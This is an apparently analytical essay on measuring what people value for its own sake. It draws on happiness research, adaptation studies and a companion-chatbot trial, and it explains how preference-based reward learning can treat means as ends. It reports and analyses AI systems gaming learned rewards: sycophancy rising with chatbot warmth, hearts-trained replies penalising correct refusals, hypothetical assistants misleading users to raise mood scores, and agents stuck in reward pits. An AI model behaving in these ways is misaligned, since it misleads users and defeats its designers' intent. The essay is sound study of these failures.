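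Kahneman and Deaton had missed this because their poll asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had felt happy, or worried, for much of the previous day. Most people with high incomes said yes to the pleasant feelings and no to the unpleasant ones, so the questions could identify unhappy people but not distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy. Killingsworth had missed the levelling off because he looked only at averages.

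The whole effect is small, with median happiness differing by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Kahneman and Deaton found that a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as a headache. These are comparisons between people, so they don't show the effect of a pay rise. But if money has so little to do with how people feel, those who work hard for more of it are either wrong about what it will do for them or want it for something besides their own feelings. The students who chose the better-paid job while expecting to be less happy in it were in the second group.

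### Wanting and liking

A person can also pursue something eagerly without enjoying it or thinking it worthwhile. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson use "wanting" for the drive to seek something and "liking" for the pleasure of getting it. In *Liking, wanting, and the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction* (2016), they argue that wanting depends on large, robust brain systems that use the chemical messenger dopamine, while liking depends on smaller, more fragile systems and does not need dopamine.

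Berridge told the podcast Hear This Idea (2020) that he began his career convinced that dopamine was pleasure, and that it was painful to get results that didn't fit. In a 1989 experiment, he, Robinson and a colleague destroyed nearly all the dopamine in part of rats' brains. The rats stopped feeding themselves, but they made the same licking movements as healthy rats when the researchers put sugar solution into their mouths. This suggests that they still liked the sugar.

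Addiction seems to separate the two in the other direction. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, restate their theory that drugs can make vulnerable people's wanting system oversensitive for a long time. These people crave the drug more and more, especially when reminded of it, while their enjoyment of it stays the same or fades.

Wanting something strongly is therefore poor evidence that a person values it as an end. Someone who has given up smoking may feel a powerful urge when she walks past the place where she used to smoke, even though she no longer enjoys cigarettes and believes they will kill her. It helps to ask whether she would be glad to lose the desire. Most people trying to quit would take a pill that stopped them craving cigarettes, but hardly any parent would take one that stopped them caring about their children.

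Reward models trained on clicks are likely to confuse intrinsic values with instrumental ones. If a woman opens a news app 40 times a day, the model will score the app highly. Recording her mood could correct this. If she feels no better while reading than before, she probably isn't opening the app for pleasure. She may still want to be well informed, so an assistant using the model would have to ask her before hiding the app.

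### Whether feeling is the only end

Adding up people's feelings would be enough if good experiences were the only thing they wanted for its own sake, as hedonists about motivation believe. The low scores for work don't contradict this view, because people may put up with work for the sake of pleasant evenings, which the sum also includes. When someone takes a job that she expects to make her less happy, she may have learned to want money because it used to bring her pleasure, as Mill described. The usual rivals to pleasure, such as friendship, knowledge and success, also tend to feel good. It is hard to see why anyone would want a friendship in which neither friend ever enjoyed the other's company or took comfort from it.

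But a thing can feel good because we want it. Joseph Butler, an 18th-century bishop, pointed out that many pleasures depend on a desire for something other than pleasure. The players who steered past the barriers were probably pleased because they wanted to steer well, and someone who didn't care about steering would have felt little. Mill's account of money doesn't help the hedonist much either, because if a man now wants money whether or not it brings him pleasure, money is one of his ends, however he came to want it.

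The mother who wants her children to do well after her death is even harder for a hedonist to explain. If she wants only the comfort of believing that they will, as a hedonist might say, then a comforting lie should suit her as well as the truth, and few mothers would agree. Many people's refusal to enter Nozick's experience machine also suggests that they want more than pleasant experiences. Hedonism is probably wrong about what many people want, though it may be right about what makes a life good.

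Records of feelings can't show which values are intrinsic, because they contain only feelings. Krueger and colleagues accept that their accounts leave out people's sense of fulfilment, and that health surely matters apart from its effect on mood. They also note that if people learned to sleep half as much and felt no worse, the summary measures would not improve, even though everyone would have gained several hours a day.

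### Systems trained on users' feelings

An AI system rewarded according to its users' momentary feelings would serve something that nearly everyone wants for its own sake. The most literal attempt at this is *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025), in which a system generated several replies to the same message and a simulated user reacted to each. The system earned +1 for a positive emotion, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a negative one. Comparing replies to the same message is sensible because it teaches the system to break bad news kindly. But if a hotel is full, a user would be most pleased to hear that it has a room, and the system would be rewarded for saying so long before she learned the truth at the reception desk.

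Companies can already train chatbots on real users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the hearts that people can attach to replies from Meta's chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, and a heart is a looser sign of feeling than a rating. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it, at different weights, with models for helpfulness and safety. Users gave 28% more hearts to the version trained with the largest weight on hearts.

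The chatbot also became more "bubbly", and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so when the chatbot was trained too hard to earn hearts, it started repeating "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model also sometimes gave correct refusals lower scores, because people rarely send a heart after a refusal. Han and colleagues say that hearts are a proxy for satisfaction and need to be balanced against other goals.

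Better measurement of feelings would not remove every problem. Blain and Rutledge's formula can be rewritten as

b·w − (b − a)·p.

Since b is larger than a, a player with lower expectations ends up happier whether she wins or loses. If the same held outside a game about cars, an assistant could improve its score by telling a traveller that her flight will probably be cancelled. She would be delighted if it left on time and less upset if it didn't. She would also worry while she waited, so this would work best if her feelings were recorded only afterwards. She would plan her trip less well, and she might well prefer not to be misled, even if she never found out.

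If the assistant counted only how people feel at the time, it would also neglect anything that feels unpleasant in the moment. It would steer the woman who wants to talk to her Spanish-speaking in-laws away from dull language exercises, and a father away from bath time. Counting later feelings as well would fix some of this, but the assistant would still neglect ends whose fulfilment she will never experience, and other people whose feelings nobody recorded.

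Recent papers address users' longer-term well-being. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), a position paper, recommends asking willing users about their well-being days or weeks after a conversation, with established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models, and would train models on them only once the measures had proved valid. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), researchers trained a system on a mixture of users' behaviours chosen to reflect their long-term welfare, so that it would not be rewarded just for keeping people talking. They checked it for reward hacking (scoring well without doing what its designers wanted) and would have stopped the experiment if users' distress had risen.

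Waiting a few weeks gives the consequences of advice time to appear. If a chatbot flatters a man into quarrelling with his brother, he may rate the conversation highly that evening but rate his life lower a month later. His later rating also depends on his job, his health and perhaps the weather, so developers would need to randomly assign many users to different versions of the chatbot.

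## Following people as they get used to a change

A woman buys a house with a garden because she thinks it will make her happier. For a few months it does, but three years later she feels much as she did in her old flat. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, the return of feelings towards their earlier level after a lasting change in circumstances. Adaptation provides a natural version of the counterfactual test, because she still has the house but has lost the extra happiness. If happiness was all she wanted from the house, and she has noticed that it no longer makes her happier, she should no longer mind moving back to a flat. If she would hate to move, she probably wants the house for some other reason.

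The test works only where people really do adapt, and psychologists long overestimated how often that happens.

### From the treadmill to panel studies

In the 1970s the American psychologist Philip Brickman proposed that people judge their lives against their own recent past, so any improvement soon seems normal. The idea became famous as the "hedonic treadmill". In 1978 Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 people who had experienced neither. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the comparison group at 3.82 and the paralysed people at 2.96.

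The winners' lead could easily have been chance, but a gap of 0.86 on a five-point scale is not small. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026) recounts that an influential 1984 review still described quadriplegics as no less happy than other people. The original researchers had interviewed everyone only once, so they could not tell whether anyone's happiness had fallen and recovered. According to *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data*, David Lykken and Auke Tellegen nevertheless concluded that adaptation was quick, complete and inevitable.

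Panel studies provide much better evidence because they ask the same people the same questions every year, which records how satisfied they were before an event. *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* reports that divorce, the death of a spouse, unemployment and disability are all associated with lasting changes in satisfaction. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* describes the result as a paradigm shift. Most people's happiness is fairly stable, but it can change permanently.

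Marriage comes closest to fitting the old theory. Richard Lucas and colleagues (2003) used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 Germans and found that life satisfaction rose around the wedding and then fell back. The average lasting gain was only about a tenth of a point on a 0-to-10 scale. However, people who reacted strongly were often still far from their starting level years later. Many couples live together before they marry, so a small gain from weddings doesn't show that having a partner matters little.

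Disability has much larger effects. In German and British panels, Lucas (2007) found that life satisfaction dropped by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, with little recovery. According to Replication Index, many of these people were old and in declining health, so the results are weaker evidence of how a younger person would adjust.

People do not get used to unemployment either. Their satisfaction stays low while they are out of work and rises when they find a job. Luhmann and Eid (2009), in *Does it Really Feel the Same?*, found that repeated unemployment generally lowers satisfaction further. But this doesn't show that people value having a job for its own sake, since they may fail to adapt simply because they still need the money. In German data from 2017, unemployment lowered satisfaction with household income by about 1 point and with housing by about 0.6, and had weaker effects on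 satisfaction with health and social life.

The best evidence on money itself comes from Swedish lotteries. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Chance decides who wins, so comparing winners of large prizes with similar players is close to an experiment. The winners were more satisfied with their lives, and this effect had not faded after more than a decade, but the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, a news item from Lindqvist's institute, SOFI, lists separate questions about happiness, satisfaction with life and satisfaction with particular parts of it, such as personal finances.

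Whether people seem to adapt can depend on the question they are asked. In *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012) combined results from 188 publications on eight family and work events, covering 65,911 people. Most events affected how people judged their lives more strongly and consistently than how they felt.

Studies of housing show that results can depend on whether researchers ask people about their housing or about their life in general. Replication Index describes a German study that followed people from five years before a move to five years after it. They stayed more satisfied with their housing than they had been just before moving, but their satisfaction with life as a whole hardly changed. In a randomized experiment in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, extremely poor families received prefabricated houses to replace shacks of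 cardboard and tin. Their satisfaction with their quality of life rose, then returned to its old level within about 28 months, but they remained more satisfied with their housing.

Those families still appreciated their houses, but they probably no longer thought about them when somebody asked about life in general. The same may be true of the woman with the garden, so an assistant checking whether she still values it should ask her about the garden specifically.

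### Wrong forecasts

People choose houses, jobs and spouses partly by predicting how they will feel, which the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert call affective forecasting. They and their colleagues found that people usually know whether an event will feel good or bad, but often overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. In a 1998 study, academics waiting for a decision on tenure (a permanent post) expected a refusal to make them less happy for years. But academics who had been denied tenure within the past five years were not detectably less happy than those who had received it.

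Wilson and Gilbert give two main reasons. When people imagine an event, they forget about everything else that will fill their days, and they underestimate how good they are at making the best of a disappointment.

People make similar mistakes about illness. Riis and others (2005) used experience sampling for a week to track the moods of healthy people and of dialysis patients, whose kidneys have failed. They chose this over asking for a summary because people summing up their happiness may give too much weight to their best moments. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, report that the two groups' moods differed only slightly, although healthy people expect such patients to feel much worse.

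People do not always underestimate how much they will adapt. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2012) found in two studies that newly disabled people expected their well-being to improve significantly, but it improved little. In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, 44 patients with spinal cord injuries expected their ratings of their own health to rise more than twice as much as they later did.

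A wrong forecast can make someone pursue a means that doesn't work. An academic may want tenure only because he thinks it will make him happy. An assistant that watched him work every weekend for six years might conclude that tenure is one of his ends. It would then keep helping him towards tenure even after he had learned that it wouldn't make him happier and had lost interest. But if he wants tenure for the security, or for the freedom to choose his own research, learning that it won't make him happier gives him little reason to stop pursuing it.

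### Why people still want what barely affects their mood

Researchers have studied this question most closely in people with colostomies. A colostomy brings the end of the bowel out through the abdomen, so that waste collects in a bag. Loewenstein and Ubel asked patients to imagine they had 10 years left to live, and to say how much of that time they would give up to have normal bowels for the rest. The median answer was 18 months, or 15%, although the patients' moods were similar to those of people without colostomies. In an older study, many dialysis patients would have given up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys.

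There are at least three ways to explain such answers:

- The patients think normal bowels would make them happier, and they are wrong.
- They want normal bowels for some reason other than happiness.
- They are in fact less happy than other people, but they have come to use the happiness scale differently.

An assistant would need to know which is true. If a patient considering a risky operation is mistaken about how he will feel afterwards, the assistant should tell him so before he decides. In the other two cases, the similar happiness scores are no reason to discourage him.

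Loewenstein, Ubel and their colleagues tested the first explanation by trying to correct the belief. They had people think back to good and bad events and consider whether their feelings had faded faster than they would have predicted. After this exercise, people gave higher ratings to the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated lower leg. But in a further experiment, the exercise had no significant effect on how many years of life people would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid paraplegia, a colostomy, an amputation or chronic pain.

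This suggests that people want to be healthy for more than the happiness they expect from it. Most of those who chose the healthy life in Adler and colleagues' survey seemed to want it for more than that too. The evidence would be stronger if the exercise had clearly changed what people believed. Someone who has just spent ten minutes thinking about how feelings fade can guess what the researchers want to hear, and may raise her rating without changing her mind.

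Answers about giving up years of life are also a crude measure. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a study in which people chose between two operations for colon cancer, each of which cured 80% of patients without complications. With the first, the remaining 20% died. With the second, 16% died and 4% survived with a complication, such as a colostomy. More than 90% of people said they would rather live with each of the complications than die, so they should have preferred the second operation, but most chose the first. Mentioning a colostomy seems to put people off. This might explain some of the 18 months, though the patients who gave that answer at least knew what living with a colostomy was like.

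In another study, people said how much healthy life they would give up for a better final month, for instance one with less pain or more say in their treatment. The median was 7.2 to 7.7 months for a single improvement, but only 8.3 months for all four together. Giving up that much for one better month is hard to explain if people care only about the sum of their feelings over time. Under Benjamin and colleagues' test for double counting, the small increase for all four could mean that the improvements overlap almost completely. It seems more likely that people named a number of months that expressed how much they cared about dying well. Such answers are better evidence that something matters to people than of how much it matters.

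### Whether the scale has shifted

After weeks in hospital, a patient may rate an ordinary day 8 out of 10 when she would once have rated it 6. Psychologists call this scale recalibration. Loewenstein and Ubel found it in older people, who mean something different by "perfect health" than young people do and so report a smaller decline than they have had.

To test whether patients give high ratings because illness has made them more generous with their numbers, researchers asked people with diabetes or emphysema, and people without these conditions, to rate the quality of life with 26 other problems, including dandruff, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia. More generous patients should have rated life with these problems higher than healthy people did, but they didn't. The patients also ranked their own condition as less serious relative to the other problems than healthy people did, which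 a general shift in the scale cannot explain.

The researchers also checked whether patients were claiming to be happier than they were. They telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and told half that the call came from their clinic and half that it came from a university studying life satisfaction in the area. Both groups reported similar satisfaction with their lives.

These are good tests, but they don't establish how happy patients are. Comparing patients with other people can miss a loss that shows up when researchers compare people with their earlier selves, as Lucas did. His panels also measured satisfaction with life, which may stay low after moods have recovered. Some of the patients who would give up years of life may therefore be right to expect more satisfaction in return, even if their moods wouldn't improve.

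Patients' expectations can matter too. In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed 71 patients after a colostomy or a similar operation. The operation was permanent for 30 of them, and the other 41 had reason to hope that surgeons would later reverse it. Patients rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 7 and placed their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best).

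| | One week after leaving hospital | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Life satisfaction, reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Ladder, permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Ladder, reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |

Patients with permanent colostomies and patients with reversible ones reported similar trouble with symptoms, but only the permanent group became more satisfied. Smith and colleagues suggest that people who expect to recover may put off coming to terms with their condition, or may keep comparing their lives with the better ones they expect to have. Hardly anybody would choose a permanent colostomy over a reversible one, so satisfaction is a bad guide here to what people want.

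Only 33 patients gave ratings at both the beginning and the end of the study. Surgeons had already reversed some of the temporary colostomies, which removed those patients from the comparison. The remaining patients with temporary colostomies may have been unusually disappointed because they were still waiting for a reversal. Patients may also have come to understand the ladder differently. If a patient comes to accept that she will always have a colostomy, the best life still possible for her is one with a colostomy, so she can rate her life higher on the ladder without it getting any better.

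People who have lived both with and without a colostomy may still misjudge what life with one was like. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 patients, 100 of whom had since had their colostomies reversed. These former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as little as 567 members of the public who took an online survey. The researchers suspect that the former patients relied on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected them rather than on accurate memories.

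The former patients may also have had a worse time than the current ones and remembered it fairly well. Their colostomies all turned out to be reversible, and in *Happily Hopeless* the patients who hoped for a reversal were the ones who did not adapt. To test this, researchers would have to record patients' feelings before a reversal and compare them with what the same patients recalled afterwards.

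### Which measure should count

Economists judge how good an option is by people's choices ("decision utility") or by their feelings ("experience utility"). Daniel Kahneman proposed that governments rely more on experience utility, since people often choose badly. Loewenstein and Ubel agree that choices are a poor guide when people mispredict their feelings or act in the heat of the moment. But they argue that a government that relied only on experience utility would see little reason to prevent paraplegia or kidney failure.

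They think the main problem is that people care about things that have little effect on their moods. A scholar may endure misery to leave behind a great book. A wine connoisseur may enjoy most bottles less than a beginner does, but few connoisseurs would want to lose their palate. People also want to be able to do things, whether or not they ever do them. Better measures of happiness would not solve this problem.

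Loewenstein and Ubel therefore want people to decide for themselves after learning, thoroughly and convincingly, how others in each situation really feel. For public policy, they suggest giving this information to a random sample of citizens, who would then discuss what to do. They admit that informing people this well is hard. Nobody has found a way to make a healthy person appreciate what it is like to have got used to a colostomy, and people choose differently depending on whether they hear about a treatment's risks or its benefits first.

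This is a sensible rule for helping someone, and an assistant could follow it. It is less useful for finding out what people value intrinsically, because it corrects only their beliefs about their feelings. A patient who knows that a reversal won't improve his mood may still want one so that he can swim. An assistant that asked him why he wanted it might suggest a waterproof cover, which would suit him just as well if swimming is his only reason. If he still wants the operation, he may value having a body that works normally for its own sake.

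### A month with a companion chatbot

People also get used to AI systems. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran two randomized trials in which 3,534 people in the United Kingdom talked to versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a downloadable language model from Meta. The researchers made the model warmer or colder with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to or subtracted from its internal activity. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions and talked about their supposed life experiences. The relationship-avoiding versions were formal and impersonal.

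In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. For each person, the researchers randomly chose one of five levels of warmth for the chatbot, whether it remembered earlier conversations, and whether the conversations covered emotional topics or debates about UK policy. In the other trial, 1,506 people had one session and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later.

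After every chat, people in the main trial rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the 20th, the gap was 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones, so the rise accounted for slightly more than half of the change. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two.

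Meanwhile, people became sadder when each week's conversations ended. Each week they rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", a measure of what Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. Ratings averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. They rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones. Over the same weeks, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot.

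Kirk and colleagues use this sadness as their measure of "wanting" when they sort people into four groups, and ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was as their measure of "liking":

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. That figure covers every version of the chatbot, including the coldest, and counts anyone whose estimated wanting rose and liking fell, however slightly. Wanting rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 41.1%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% (0.682 × 0.411) would be in this group. The actual share was lower because people who came to like the chatbot more also tended to want it more.

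The comparison between versions is more informative. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. When they compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version to people who discussed politics with a cold one, the estimate was one more person for every 11.

Sadness at an ending also differs somewhat from the drive that Robinson and Berridge call wanting, since a reader can be sad to finish a novel without any urge to start it again. Much of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good. Two other measures are closer to a drive. People who had used the warm versions scored about 6 points higher on how likely they were to seek companionship from AI in future. Everyone could also stay at the end to say goodbye, which took time and earned them nothing,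 and 44% did, but warm versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones overall.

After a month, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04, which could easily be chance). People who had talked about emotional topics were in slightly worse emotional health than those who had talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. People felt a little better just after chatting with a warm version, but this benefit shrank over the month.

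Someone who turns to a friendly chatbot to become less lonely may therefore be relying on a means that doesn't work, at least over a month. If she simply enjoys the company, the health results are no reason for her to stop.

The advantage might also have faded partly because people changed how they used the rating scale. Each person used only one version, so people with a cold chatbot may have come to expect less, and people with a warm one more. That would bring the two groups' ratings closer together even if nobody's enjoyment had changed. The researchers could have checked this by letting people try the other version at the end and choose between them.

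Either way, ratings from a first conversation overstate how much people will prefer a warm chatbot later, and developers often train reward models on such ratings. In this trial, they would have overestimated the advantage nearly threefold. The warm versions were still ahead after 20 sessions, so developers who cared only about engagement would have made the same choice. But the model's score on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose from 37% at the coldest setting the researchers tried to 89% at the warmest. Some developers would accept more sycophancy for an 11-point gain but not for a 4-point one.

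Developers could get a better estimate by asking people to rate a chatbot after several weeks of use, or by training on feedback given in hindsight. Asking new users to predict how they will feel in a month would be cheaper, but people misjudge how they would feel about losing tenure, and they may not be much better at predicting when they will tire of a chatbot's jokes.

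## How reward learning turns means into ends

Developers who wait a month before collecting ratings still have to turn those ratings into a reward function. The standard method for doing this ignores what people expect to happen after the examples they see, so it can reward a means as if it were an end. A system trained on that reward function may keep pursuing the means without ever reaching the end people want.

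### Comparing short clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the method to train simulated robots and systems that play Atari video games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of video clips, each clip one or two seconds long. A typical comparison took them 3 to 5 seconds. They kept comparing clips of each system's latest behaviour while it was training.

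If Σr̂(A) is the learned reward in clip A, added up over its steps, the standard assumption that only the reward within the clips matters becomes

P(A chosen over B) = σ(Σr̂(A) − Σr̂(B)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make people's actual choices most likely.

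*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this assumption looks wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car about to crash escapes with a scrape. The scrape is the only bad thing that happens in either clip, so the formula predicts that people will prefer the clip of the car about to hit the wall.

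Knox and colleagues tested the assumption on 50 people, who first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and most moves cost a dollar or two. The participants then made 1,812 choices between short clips of the van. Their choices depended on how much the van's prospects improved during a clip as well as on the money it made or lost. The researchers collected a second batch of comparisons purely to help the standard formula, because without them it had produced a van that did worse than one driving at random.

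This is good evidence that people look ahead, because the researchers had taught the participants the rewards and so knew what each clip was worth. It doesn't show how far ahead people look when they compare two chatbot answers.

Marklund and Van Roy describe such choices with a slightly longer formula. A person adds the reward in each clip to the value, V, of the state in which the clip ends:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(Σr(A) + V(end of A) − Σr(B) − V(end of B)).

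The bootstrapped return is the sum of reward and the value of the final state. The car heading for the wall ends in a state with very low value, so this formula predicts that people will prefer the scrape.

### How value ends up in the reward function

Suppose people choose by the longer formula and a developer fits the shorter one. In a 2025 paper published at AAAI 2026, Marklund and colleagues prove what happens when each clip shows only a single move, the shortest length possible. Both clips start in the same state, s, but one ends in state x and the other in state y.

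The person counts r(s) in both clips, so it cancels out, and her choice depends only on V(x) − V(y). The reward model also gives both clips the same credit for s, so it can explain her choice only by the difference between r̂(x) and r̂(y). With unlimited data, the best fit is therefore

r̂(x) − r̂(y) = V(x) − V(y).

If chains of such comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant, even though the developer asked for reward.

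Testing the reward model on new choices of the same kind would not reveal the error. The model predicts these choices perfectly, because people make them as if value were reward.

Longer clips contain more of the rewards that people care about, so the standard method then learns a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues define the degree of conflation, β, by

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV,

ignoring any constant and any positive multiple, neither of which affects what the system will do in a world that never ends. If β is 0, the reward function is correct. In the theorem about single moves, β is 1.

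### Getting stuck next to the goal

Marklund and colleagues then use a world with three states to show how much harm a small β can do. The system spends most of its time in the common state, where the reward is 0. Whenever it tries to leave, it has a small chance, ε, of reaching the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, where the reward is a large number, M. After the terminal goal it always returns to the common state.

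With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a system that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It gets a total reward of 20 − 1 = 19 over 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best possible result. The worst is to stay at the instrumental goal, where its reward is −1 at every step.

Now suppose the learned reward function assigns 1 to the instrumental goal and is otherwise correct. Moving on earns (1 + 20)/102, or about 0.21 per step, but staying earns 1. A system that maximizes the learned reward will therefore stay at the instrumental goal forever, where the true reward is −1.

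Even a much smaller error would be enough. If the instrumental goal gives a reward of x, staying is better whenever x is greater than (x + 20)/102. This holds when x is above about 0.2, which is 1% of the reward at the terminal goal.

A reward model that has learned value makes a far bigger error. Because this world never ends, Marklund and colleagues measure value as the total by which future reward exceeds its long-run average. Setting the value of the common state to 0 gives:

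| State | True reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 18.6 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.8 |

The instrumental goal is the worst state to stay in, but its value is almost as high as the terminal goal's, because the system can reach the terminal goal from it in one step. With these numbers, the system gets stuck at the instrumental goal once β exceeds about 0.06, so a reward function that is 94% reward and 6% value leads to the worst possible behaviour. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough.

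The danger arises in this world because the system cannot often visit the state with the high reward, and it can stay indefinitely in a state that has high value but a reward well below average. If the system always left the common state at the first attempt, it could reach the terminal goal every third step, and the learned reward function would have to assign a reward of more than 10 to the instrumental goal before staying there became worthwhile.

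Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise in many real environments with these features, but they have proved it only for this example. They also say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real reward models, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

Their real-world examples are hypothetical. In one, developers train an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder on choices between transcripts of professional sessions. Therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion, such as washing her hands, first for a minute and then for longer periods. If the reward model treats a minute's resistance as good in itself, the AI therapist may keep asking for one minute, because it gets no more reward once a patient recovers and stops coming. In another, people want a system to shut down. If the system gets reward for each step towards shutting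 down, it may keep taking such steps and never finish.

### Why shaping does not cause this

Potential-based shaping also rewards a system for reaching a means, but it subtracts the bonus when the system leaves. If we use the values above as potentials, the system gains 18.6 when it arrives at the instrumental goal and nothing more for staying there. A conflated reward function gives a reward again at every step the system stays.

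Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that people's foresight can lead to the harmless kind of reward function. They assume that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the system's decisions fall short of the best ones available. If a developer fits the standard formula to choices made this way, the learned function approximates each action's "advantage", which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for worse ones, by the amount they fall short. The exact advantage is the true reward after shaping with value as the potential, so it leads to the same behaviour as the true reward.

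The table shows what a system would score per step in the three-state world under four reward functions.

| Reward function | Always moving on | Staying at the instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.19 | −1 |
| True reward, except 1 at the instrumental goal | 0.21 | 1 |
| Value | 0.38 | 18.6 |
| Advantage | 0 | −1.19 |

Advantage lowers the true scores by 0.19 in both columns, so moving on is still better.

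What the system learns therefore depends on what people have in mind when they compare clips. A rater who sees the system waiting next to its goal may think that it is in an excellent position or that it is wasting time. Her choices will teach the system to stay there if she judges its position, but to continue to the goal if she judges its decisions.

In practice, a reward model never learns the advantage exactly. Adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change which of two equally long clips scores higher, so people's choices between such clips cannot determine the constant. But the constant can reverse a system's behaviour. A system that loses 1 point per step until it finishes a task will hurry, but if an added constant turns the loss into a gain, it will never finish.

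Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated runs on 90 small grids. In each run, they compared a system that treated the learned advantage as reward with one that took the action with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the result matched the prediction that the first system would never finish the task if it could gain learned reward by going round in a loop, and would always finish if every loop lost it reward. This could help or hurt performance, depending on whether finishing was the right thing to do. Showing people clips that continue past the end of the task, with no further reward, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

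Feedback from real people can also create such loops. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Mark Ho and others, who found that people teaching with rewards and punishments often respond to how good an action is compared with the best one, rather than to its immediate reward. When a system treated this feedback as reward, it had an incentive to remain in states that were not rewarding. This could happen if people praise every step forward but don't take the praise back when the system goes back to where it started.

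### What happened in Atari games

The best-known example of a system getting stuck is in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018). They trained systems on nine games, using recordings of an expert player and comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb a ladder to get a key. Marklund and colleagues describe trained systems that climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, a system kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch him.

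Raters who looked ahead probably did not cause this, although it looks just like the three-state example. In most of these experiments, a program rated the clips by which one scored more points in the game. The reward models that led to the worst exploits seem to have come from such experiments. Ibarz and colleagues blame poorly timed rewards. If a clip in which the player gets the key beats one in which he doesn't, the comparison does not show which of the clip's 25 steps earned the points, so the reward model can give some of the credit to being at the top of the ladder. The model can therefore reward a means even when the rater ignores the future.

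The human raters provide better evidence of conflation. They were contractors told to judge only the outcome they could see. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the system could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the system became passive. They also preferred clips in which the system seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the system repeated the same fruitless movements.

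In those three games, systems trained on human choices did clearly worse than those trained on the program's choices. Conflation was one reason, but the contractors also made mistakes in 5 to 10% of comparisons, which particularly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. However, human choices worked better than the program's in Beamrider, probably because the contractors looked ahead and rewarded useful progress.

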